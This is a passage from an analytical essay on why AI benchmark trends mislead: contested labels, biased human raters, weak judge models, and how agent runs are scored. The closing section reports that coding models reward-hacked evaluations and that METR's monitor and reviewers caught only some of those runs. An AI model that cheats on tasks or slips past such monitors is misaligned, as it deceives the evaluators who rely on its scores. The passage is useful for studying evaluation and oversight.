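*K* is the number of possible labels. *H* is the entropy of the labels in bits, which is zero if everyone agrees and grows as opinion spreads out, and *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *e*. For a 70/30 split between two possible labels, the inequality gives a minimum error of 30%, which is the true minimum. With seven possible labels and the same split between two of them, the true minimum is still 30%, but the inequality guarantees only about 13%. Inoshita therefore calculates the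 minimum directly for the main results and uses Fano's inequality as a check, applying it to each comment separately because averaging the entropies first would weaken the bound.

Having few annotators makes questions look less contested than they are. If qualified people split 70/30 on a question, three of them will all agree 37% of the time. The irreducible error for such questions is 30%, but estimates from raw votes would average 21% with three annotators and 25% with five. Corrections can overshoot, as in Inoshita's simulations with three annotators, where the raw estimate was 7 points too low and a standard correction made it 6 points too high. With five annotators, both were off by about 4 points.

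With the emotions in GoEmotions grouped into seven classes, a widely available classifier disagreed with the annotators on 38.8% of comments. By the cautious estimate, 15.0 of those percentage points, or 38.6% of the classifier's errors, were irreducible. Changing the settings lowered that share, but never below about 34%, and Inoshita concludes that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. Less cautious methods gave shares as high as 103%, which would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. Inoshita treats this as a warning that the estimated minimum is too high, not as a sign of superhuman performance.

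The one-third figure is specific to that classifier. GPT-4o-mini made more errors, so the same irreducible part was only 28.5% of its total. The upper figures make trends harder to read, because they leave open whether the classifier could still avoid most of its errors or almost none. More labels per item should narrow the gap between the low and high estimates. That gap was about ten points on GoEmotions, with emotions grouped into four classes, and about five on BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with 8.5 annotators per text, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

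### What to do with contested questions

As systems improve, contested questions make up more of what they still get wrong. *KAIO* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a Korean mathematics benchmark, says that above a score of about 80% the remaining errors often come from ambiguity and inconsistent labels. The paper does not measure this, but ChaosNLI supports it for natural language inference. Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples where annotators agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least.

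Benchmark makers can drop contested questions. Suppose a test has 800 clear questions and 200 contested ones. An older system scores 75% on the clear questions and 50% on the contested ones, and a newer system scores 95% and 55%. Their overall scores are 70% and 87%. Without the contested questions, their scores are 75% and 95%, so the trend is steeper and approaches 100% sooner. If the makers drop the contested questions between testing the older system and the newer one, the published score rises from 70% to 95%, and 8 of those 25 points come from the change in the test. The shorter test also no longer measures how systems handle questions on which people disagree.

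Researchers also have to choose how much agreement is enough to treat a label as true. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) treats a pair as having a single true label if at least 80 of 100 annotators agree. Small panels cannot apply such a rule reliably. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used 12 pairs that five people had labelled unanimously to catch inattentive annotators. At least ten new annotators labelled each pair, and they disagreed on these too, with legitimate explanations.

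Another option is adjudication, in which experts review conflicting labels and settle on one. This corrects plain mistakes, which makes real progress easier to see, but on contested questions it makes one side's reading the official answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data give an idea of how often this could happen. Most of an annotator's colleagues did not endorse 118 of the explanations for a neutral label, but the annotators who wrote them stood by 92 on review. A panel deciding by majority would have overruled those annotators. Near the top of the scale, scores based on adjudicated labels partly measure how well a system predicts the adjudicators' opinions, so a new panel could change the trend even if the systems stayed the same.

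Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, prefer to keep all the answers. The system gives a probability for each label, and the score measures how far those probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each label. This can produce a different trend from accuracy. On the MNLI pairs, the large version of RoBERTa matched the old labels 67% of the time, up from 64% for the base version. But its distance from the human distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, rose slightly from 0.307 to 0.311. Assigning equal probability to every label gave 0.302, while a second group of people came within 0.07 of the first. These are old models, but researchers still use ChaosNLI this way, for example to study step-by-step reasoning in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

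The drawback is the number of people required. Crowdworkers without special training could label a ChaosNLI example in 10 to 20 seconds, so its 464,500 labels cost up to five cents each, or about $23,000 in total. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, used two specialists per question and would need a hundred to get the same detail.

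## Human raters who compare outputs

Specialists would not agree on an answer key for a business plan, so evaluators of such work often show a rater two outputs for the same task and ask which is better. A formula converts the win rates into one rating per system. The apparent steepness of a trend in these ratings depends partly on how much of the real difference between two outputs the raters can see.

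### From votes to ratings

The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Evaluators usually express it on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one system's rating is *D* points above another's, its probability of winning a comparison is

***P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))**

The rating gap between two systems is *D* = 400 log₁₀(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that the first system beats the second. Systems with equal ratings each win half the time, and a system 400 points ahead wins ten times out of eleven. A program looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes.

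Suppose system A's output is better than system B's in 90% of pairs, a gap of 382 points. The raters perceive the difference in half of the pairs and guess in the rest. They choose A in 45% of all pairs because they see that it is better, and in another 25% by guessing, so the measured win rate is 70% and the gap shrinks to 147 points. In the score relation, these raters have *s* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.25.

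| True win rate | True gap | Measured win rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 57% | 49 |
| 90% | 382 | 70% | 147 |
| 99% | 798 | 74.5% | 186 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 74.95% | 190 |

With these raters, no system can beat another more than 75% of the time, so a direct comparison can't measure a gap above 191 points. The gap between two systems' ratings can exceed that limit if the raters also compare them with systems of intermediate strength. A real gap of 382 points, split into four equal steps, would measure about 47 points per step, or 187 in total, so the measured gap depends on which systems the raters compare.

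If raters consistently see the difference in only half of the pairs and guess on the rest, a trend made of small steps stays straight but looks about half as steep. If they see fewer of the differences as systems improve, the measured trend flattens. A real step of 100 points shows up as 49 points when raters see the difference in half of the pairs, and as 24 points when they see it in a quarter.

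### Length, layout and tone

Raters who cannot judge the substance of an answer may go by its length, formatting or confident tone instead of guessing. If they again can't tell which answer is better in half of the pairs, and always choose the longer one in those pairs, a new model that is no better than the old one but always writes more would win 75% of the time and gain 191 points. A model that is better in 90% of pairs but always writes less would win only 45% of the time and rank below its predecessor.

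Raters' preference for longer answers can inflate a trend and later flatten it. Ratings rise while developers teach their models to write longer answers, and the extra gains stop once every model does so. The substance of the answers might have improved steadily throughout, or not at all.

### The translation dispute of 2018

Machine translation had an early dispute about what raters could see. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined human parity to mean that people's scores for machine and human translations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A system can meet this definition because it translates well, but also because the test is too small to detect a difference or the raters miss the system's mistakes.

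*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the claim of parity by having professional translators compare human and machine translations for accuracy and fluency, either as single sentences or as whole documents. The raters preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents. Some errors are hard or impossible to spot in one sentence. If a system translates a person's name in two different ways, for example, each sentence looks fine by itself.

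Toral and colleagues also used professional translators in a reassessment that year and again found a gap between machine and human work. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people evaluate translations, cites a further reassessment of claims of parity and "super-human performance" at a 2019 competition. A trend line based on isolated sentences would have reached the human level in 2018, while one based on documents would still have been below it, and recruiting more people to read isolated sentences would not have removed that difference.

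### Chatbot Arena

The best-known ratings of chatbots come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers from several universities launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected over 3 million votes by 2025.

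To check the quality of visitors' votes, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had experts judge a random sample of the same comparisons and fact-check the answers with search engines. Visitors agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time in one set of comparisons and 89.8% in the other. The paper attributes most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Every sampled comparison was between GPT-4 Turbo and a clearly weaker model, so the differences should have been easier to see than those between two leading models.

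The site's operators have tried to remove the influence of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examines why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Its correction adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences in length and formatting between two answers, so that the ratings reflect only what those differences do not explain, and this changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji count and to tone, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

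These corrections can remove too much. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and adjusting for length would then take away some of the credit it deserves. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) acknowledge in their post on tone that positive answers may also tend to be better. A style correction also cannot recover what voters missed. If half of them chose the longer answer because they could not judge the content, those votes contain no information about the content, and the measured gap stays smaller than the real one after the adjustment.

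Developers can also pick their best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises private testing on the site and selective publication of the scores. If a company tested ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would exceed the true one by about 15 points on average. Arena, as the site is now called, disputes parts of the critique. It says it shows visitors the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience.

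Votes on the site only partly fit the idea that people guess when two answers are alike. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that visitors called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated models. When visitors did choose between versions of one model, their votes were more lopsided than the ratings implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, a gap of 105 rating points. The two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, or 73 points. One explanation is that the few differences between two similar answers stand out.

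This affects measured trends because the ratings understate how clearly people prefer a new version of a model to the old one. But the effect is fairly small on average, and correcting for it barely changed the leaderboard order. The result doesn't show how often voters miss a factual error that neither answer's wording reveals.

### Rising standards

Raters can also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

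The increase also appeared when the same voters were followed over time, so newcomers with higher standards cannot explain all of it. Prompts may have become harder, but the increase remained after adjusting for language, topic and difficulty. These adjustments relied on labels because the public data do not include the prompts.

People's preferences between the two answers changed much less. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have won about 78% of comparisons with one from May 2023, a gain of 220 Elo points. The share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so the improvement was visible in the pairwise votes but not in how often people rejected both answers.

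### GDPval

Arena visitors judge answers to whatever they ask, while OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses professionals to judge work from their own field. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote or writing an investigator's report. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared each model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each took over an hour.

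The experts often disagreed, with average agreement of 70.8% on OpenAI's measure. This measure gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict, half credit when only one of them calls a tie, and none when they prefer different outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues say Cohen's kappa does not suit verdicts that run from loss through tie to win. An automated grader based on GPT-5 had 65.7% agreement with the experts. Its agreement was lower on output from OpenAI's stronger models, a known weakness of models that judge the output of similar models.

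A rough calculation ignores ties and assumes that experts guess whenever they can't see which output is better. With 70.8% agreement, experts would see the difference in about 42% of pairs if they all saw it in the same pairs. If they noticed differences independently, each would see the better output in about 64% of pairs. The illustration in which raters perceive half of the differences falls between these values. But some of the disagreement surely reflects taste, since one accountant may value brevity and another detail, so the calculation probably overstates how often experts guess.

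Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement should fall as models approach human quality, because there is less difference to see. If models then pull well ahead, agreement should rise again, provided the experts can tell. If it stays low, the experts are either missing the improvement or disagreeing about what good work is.

OpenAI also had other experts review the comparisons that GPT-5 lost. In 23% of the ratings, these experts judged GPT-5's work better than the human's. In about 29%, they rated it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest, acceptable but weaker than the human's. Because OpenAI reviewed only the losses, it didn't measure how many of GPT-5's wins a second expert would have reversed.

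Presentation affects the results here too. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, the best result in the original study, and did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. The Decoder (2025) notes that models can gain points from neat formatting without better content, an advantage that disappears in plain text. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5 to check its files for errors and formatting faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain reflects better work, since clients care whether a slide is legible.

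The experts may also have recognised which work came from an AI system, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that little is known about what leads experts to judge work as a paying customer would rather than by superficial features. In one of its newer tests, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis has outputs compared separately for rigour and for how professional they look.

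Scores have risen quickly since the first study. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, counting wins and ties. In April, Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results OpenAI published in September with *GPT-6 Astra*, its newest model, do not include GDPval.

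### Ties and near-certain wins

When ties count as successes, raters who miss differences can make a weak system look strong. Suppose a system's work is worse than a professional's in 90% of cases and better in 10%, but expert raters can't see a difference in half of all pairs and call those ties. The system wins 5% of the comparisons and ties 50%, so it scores 55%. If a tie counted as half a win, the system would score 30%.

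Counting ties also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, while another version of GPT-5.2 got 71% from 50% wins and 21% ties. The two versions are three points apart by the combined score and ten by wins alone. Brand and Burnham prefer the combined score because on some tasks the human's work may leave so little room for improvement that even a perfect system might only tie.

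A win rate against human work becomes less informative as systems approach 100%. Going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 7 Elo points, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 122. If each of 220 tasks counted as one independent comparison, a measured win rate of 95% could plausibly reflect a true win rate anywhere from 92% to 98%. The system's lead over the professionals would then be between about 420 and 680 points. Near 50%, the same number of tasks would give the gap to within about 46 points either way.

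Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval has no upper limit, because its makers could replace the human work with the output of ever stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version that does this. A panel of judge models compares AI systems' outputs with one another, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Comparing systems with each other solves the problem of systems nearly always beating the professionals, but it does not help if the graders cannot tell two excellent reports apart. The new ratings also show how far systems are from each other, not from human work.

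### Why more votes are not enough

Collecting more votes reduces random error but does not remove the bias that guessing introduces, so the common reply that individual mistakes cancel out is only partly right. For the raters who see half of the differences, 10,000 votes would determine the win rate to within about one percentage point. But the measured rate would be 70% instead of the true 90%, because guesses move the average towards 50% however many votes there are.

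Several votes on the same pair can help more, as long as different raters notice different things. If each rater independently recognizes the better output in half of the pairs and guesses in the rest, each is right in 75% of pairs. The majority of three raters is right in 84% of pairs, which raises the measured win rate from 70% to about 78%. With nine raters, the measured win rate reaches 86%. GDPval could get some of this benefit from its three experts per output, but Arena can't, because each comparison gets only one vote, from the visitor who wrote the prompt.

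If all the raters miss the same differences, a majority vote of nine does no better than one person, and the win rate stays at 70%. The translators who saw only isolated sentences had this problem, and Arena visitors who don't check facts would too. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that raters share, such as one for longer answers.

A change in standards that all raters share is easier to correct, because the same raters also judge systems that have not changed. Chen and colleagues used comparisons of other models to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted that amount from each model's own results. This correction reduced the average monthly increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. The method works only if old models stay in the comparisons, and it cannot detect flaws that voters have always overlooked. Finding those flaws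 requires raters with more time, more context or better tools, such as the translators who read the whole document.

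## Language models as judges

Measuring one model on GDPval took experts about a year of full-time work in total. Judge models cost far less than experts, so many evaluators use them instead. But a judge model is often no better at the task than the newest system it grades, and its mistakes can then flatten the measured trend or even reverse it.

### Three kinds of grading call

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated graders, represents a single judgement as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where the judge *J* takes an output *x* and a context *C* and returns a verdict *ŷ*. The difficulty of the judgement depends largely on what the context contains.

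A language model's task as a judge is easiest when its prompt includes a reference answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judge models a trivia question, a list of accepted answers and a system's response, with instructions based on those for human markers. The judge had to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Because the prompt supplied the accepted answers, the judge only had to recognise whether the response meant the same thing as one of them.

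For longer work, the context given to the judge can be a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. A rubric for a legal memo might give three points for citing a particular statute and seven for applying it soundly. The judge reads the memo and decides how many points it earns on each criterion, and a program adds them up. Checking the citation is close to matching a reference answer, but deciding whether the argument is sound takes legal knowledge.

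Without a reference or rubric, the judge must assess quality itself. A typical prompt, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), gives the judge a question and two systems' answers. The judge compares them on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, writes a short explanation, and ends with A, B or C, where C means a tie. A program then reads the letter. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the answers' order, their length and the systems' names.

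Evaluators can instead ask the model to score each answer separately. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that pairwise judging becomes impractical with many systems because the number of pairs grows so quickly. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring answers separately takes fewer judgments but may miss small differences.

### How often judges are right

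Thakur and colleagues chose trivia questions because people rarely disagree about which answers are correct. Their human markers agreed with the majority verdict on 98.5% of answers. They used eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules to mark nine systems' answers to 400 questions. Only GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B agreed very closely with the human markers, and even their scores differed from the human scores by up to five points. Many judges sometimes rejected answers that matched the reference word for word, so even a perfect system would have lost points.

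Some judges that agreed with people on most answers still gave scores 10 to 20 points away from the human ones. If a judge and a human marker disagree on 15% of answers and the judge is always more lenient, the score is 15 points too high. If the judge is too lenient on half of those answers and too strict on the rest, the errors cancel out. Consistent errors distort rankings less than scores. A crude rule that accepted any response containing a reference answer ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99. But a trend line also depends on the size of each gain, which such a rule can get wrong.

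*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges when they had no answer key. Eleven models answered questions and then judged whether three other, mostly weaker models had answered them correctly. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score as a judge of 91% on the questions it had answered correctly and 35% on those it had missed. All eleven judges showed a gap like this.

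The judges accepted most answers, right or wrong, and presumably fewer answers were right on the questions that the judge had missed. Lin and colleagues trace much of the gap to this, so the gap does not prove that a model cannot judge answers to questions it cannot answer itself. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 score of 89% if 80% of the answers are correct and 33% if only 20% are. That difference is close to the measured gap, although this judge knows nothing. After controlling for whether the judged answer was correct, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and judging answers to it correctly.

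*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a judge's knowledge matters. It used 160 questions from experts and compared judges' verdicts with human marks on 1,200 model answers. Judges agreed with people less on questions the judges could not answer themselves, but giving them an expert's reference answer removed most of this gap. The share of correct answers cannot explain the improvement, because only the judge's information changed. Even strong models need such help. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing when it had to pick the objectively correct answer from pairs of answers to difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions.

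The leniency that Lin and colleagues measured would also flatten a trend. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers their judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. If a judge accepts 97% of correct answers (*s* = 0.97) and 50% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.50), a system that is right half the time scores 73.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 92.3%. A real gain of 40 points then appears as about 19.

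Judges have further biases when they assess quality without a reference. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) cite studies in which models favoured their own outputs, longer answers, answers with lists, and answers in a particular position. They doubt that anyone could list and correct every such bias by hand. Training a judge on human ratings does not solve the problem either, because the judge inherits the raters' biases and inconsistencies (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025).

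As with human raters, collecting more judgments from a language model does not remove its bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested ways to find the best few candidates with a limited number of comparisons. When the method did not account for the judge's bias, choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top candidates found only from 50% to 51%.

Expert work without a simple answer is a harder test for language models as judges. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. A language model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

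Most of these figures come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer judges may do better, but they can be too expensive to test. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what a judge must be shown, stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge for this reason. GPT-5.4, which compared comments in the 2026 study of AI peer reviews, made errors even at matching, the easiest of the three jobs.

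### When the judge knows less than the system

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge model can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, gets 800 right, and evaluators use its answers as the answer key. Every system being tested gets the same 800 right, and the better ones also get some of the other 200 right. The key marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the better systems score lower.

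| System | True score | Score against the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 80% | 100% |
| System A | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 95% | 85% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 80% |

A system loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong. The judge's own answers get full marks, but a perfect system can score no higher than the judge's accuracy.

Real cases are less extreme, because two systems can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, and a better system still misses some questions that the judge gets right. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade ten leading models of July 2024, the ranking changed a lot but did not fully reverse. They also cite research showing that classifiers make similar mistakes and that a better classifier gets right most of what a worse one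 gets right. A judge is therefore especially likely to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

Evaluators often defend a judge by citing its rate of agreement with experts. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the rate was 85%. At that rate, one system's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so only a measured lead of more than 30 points would guarantee that the leading system is better. The best systems often differ by only a few points. To rank systems two points apart without further assumptions, the judge would have to agree with experts on more than 99% of each system's answers.

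### Why the newest system still needs experts

Evaluators can correct a judge's score if experts mark some of the same answers. Dorner and colleagues worked out how many expert marks the judge then saves. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The experts and the judge mark each answer simply as right or wrong.
- The experts mark a random sample, and the judge marks many more answers.
- The method for combining the marks is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average, and it ignores what the individual questions are about.
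- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the system gets right.

Under these assumptions, a judge can at most double the effective number of expert marks, so 200 marks with the judge's help give no more precision than 400 without it. The fourth assumption fits cases where the system is at least as capable as its judge and judging is about as hard as answering.

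The limit depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the experts' marks and the judge's. The best unbiased method multiplies the effective number of expert marks by at most

**1 / (1 − *ρ*²)**

and the fourth assumption means that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5.

For example, suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and a judge disagrees with the experts on 50. In the best case, the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones. Everything it accepts is correct, but half of its 100 rejections are mistakes, and the experts' marks are needed to find that share. *ρ*² is about 0.47, so 200 expert marks combined with the judge's marks are about as informative as 380 expert marks alone. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything. It still agrees with the experts on 95% of answers, but its marks provide no information, so they don't reduce the number of expert marks needed.

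Dorner and colleagues found that the possible savings on MMLU and MT-Bench were often much smaller. The factor stayed below two even for several judges that were stronger than the system they judged, and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, they also had Llama 3.1 405B give a probability for each answer instead of a verdict. The factor then rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

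The theorem covers only random samples, so evaluators might need even fewer expert marks if they choose which answers to have marked. Dorner and colleagues tried one such method, which divides the answers into groups and samples from each. For the strongest systems, adding the judge's marks still rarely more than doubled the value of the expert marks.

The latest point on a trend line takes the most expert marking to measure. A strong judge can save a lot of this work on old, weak systems, but for a system at least as good as the judge, evaluators still need at least half the expert marks they would need without one. They also need new marks for each system, because the judge's bias can differ from one to the next. The same limit applies to crowdworkers who mark a system less accurately than it answers.

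### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is to estimate *s* and *f* from the expert marks and solve the score relation for *a*: *a* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Suppose experts mark 200 randomly chosen answers from a system and find 140 correct. The judge accepts 126 of those 140 and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20. The judge then marks 5,000 more answers and accepts 69%. The corrected success rate is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70.

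The standard error of this result (the typical size of its random error) is about 3.5 points. Most of that error comes from estimating *s* and *f* on only 200 answers. Dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies every error, so the errors grow quickly as the two rates approach each other. If the rates are equal, every system gets the same expected score, and the formula divides by zero.

Prediction-powered inference, the method behind Dorner and colleagues' theorem, instead takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between the experts' and the judge's marks on the shared sample. In the example, this gives 69% + (70% − 69%) = 70%. The method then averages this corrected figure with the experts' own estimate, giving the corrected figure less weight when the judge's marks correlate less with the experts' marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no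 unbiased method is more precise.

The table shows the standard errors of both methods for judges of different quality, with the same true success rate and the same numbers of marks.

| *s* | *f* | Solving the score relation | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 7.8 points | 3.0 points |
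| 0.70 | 0.50 | 17 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 35 points | 3.2 points |

The expert marks alone give 140 out of 200, or 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Solving the score relation is less precise than using the expert marks alone, except with the best judge. The algebra behind the table shows that it can be more precise only if *ρ*² is above 0.5, which, by Dorner and colleagues' theorem, never happens with a judge that is no more accurate than the system. Prediction-powered inference with the best weighting is never less precise than the expert marks alone, but with a poor judge it is hardly more precise.

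### Limiting the judge's error rates

A method from April 2026, constrained maximum likelihood, accepts a little bias in exchange for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, the paper that introduced it, estimates failure rates, but the method works the same way for success rates. A program searches for the values of *a*, *s* and *f* that make the observed marks most probable. Each expert-marked answer falls into one of four groups:

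| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | *as* | *a*(1 − *s*) |
| Answer is wrong | (1 − *a*)*f* | (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) |

For answers that only the judge marked, the score relation gives the probability of acceptance. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the marks and adjusts the three values to maximize the product.

The constraint keeps *s* and *f* within ranges that are plausible given the expert marks, because the search can settle on unrealistic values when there are few marks. The researchers use ranges that should contain the true rate with 75% probability. In the example above, these are about 0.86 to 0.92 for *s* and 0.15 to 0.27 for *f*. The ranges narrow as experts mark more answers.

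In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version with separate error rates for answers the judge was more confident and less confident about reduced the error by up to about 30%. Achieving the same reductions by collecting more expert marks would take roughly 10% and 43% more marks. The main tests used judges much larger than the systems they marked, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca 7B, so they do not show how well the method works on a system that is better than its judge.

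If evaluators knew *s* and *f* exactly, the factor-of-two limit would not apply, and the standard error in the example would fall to 0.9 points. But reusing error rates measured on an older system can bias the corrected score. If the new system's true *s* is 0.86 and the evaluators assume 0.90, the corrected score will be about 66% instead of 70%, and collecting more marks from the judge will not fix this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* implies that errors in *s* matter more than errors in *f* for the best systems, which rarely fail.

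### When checking is easier than answering

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies when judging is about as hard as answering, but checking an answer against a good reference or rubric can be much easier. They show that if a judge makes only a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain from prediction-powered inference rises from a factor of 2 to 2/*ε*. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make 200 expert marks as informative as 4,000.

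The evidence for this is strongest for short answers. The best judges in the trivia test came within five points of the human scores, and expert references helped Krumdick and colleagues' judges on questions the judges could not answer themselves. A reference also saves expert time, because evaluators can use it to mark every later system. But the reference has to be correct, and the people who wrote the answer keys for the hardest exams often made mistakes.

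How much a rubric helps a language model judge depends on the criteria. The model can easily check whether a memo cites a particular statute, but a criterion such as "applies it soundly" still requires a difficult judgement. On GDPval's professional tasks, where good work can take many forms, the automated grader agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other.

When systems score near 100%, even easy checks may not be accurate enough. In the trivia test, individual human markers differed from the majority verdict on about 1.5% of answers. A judge with a 1.5% error rate would make more mistakes than a system that answers 99% of the questions correctly, so the factor-of-two limit would apply again.

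## Deciding whether an agent's run counts as a success

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, writing code and running it. One attempt, or run, can produce far more material than an exam answer, and nobody reads all of it. Most agent benchmarks use a program to check only the final result. The success rate depends on how well this check matches the task and how evaluators treat runs that passed by cheating.

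### How METR reaches a verdict

METR measures time horizons on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It first chooses a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, by testing on a small set of practice tasks. It then launches six runs per task, roughly 1,000 in all. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff review to find runs in which the model may have cheated, and several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and settle their scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

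METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how much these reviews can affect a measured result. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs. Reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them and cleared the other 13. Marking those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures cut the model's 50% time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

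The reviewers looked at only 7% of the runs, so they depended on the monitor to pick the right ones. The monitor had caught 95% of the cases in a collection of earlier cheating. But such a collection contains only cheating that someone had already noticed, so the monitor may do worse on new kinds of cheating.

An earlier comparison shows that a single method can miss cases of reward hacking. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers searched the same runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a cruder monitor and by inspecting unusually high scores. The monitor found four real cases and the inspection found three, including two that the monitor also found. If the methods work independently, the monitor should have found about two-thirds of all cases, just as it found two of the inspection's three. That would make six cases in total, one of which neither method found. The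 numbers are far too small to give a reliable rate.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

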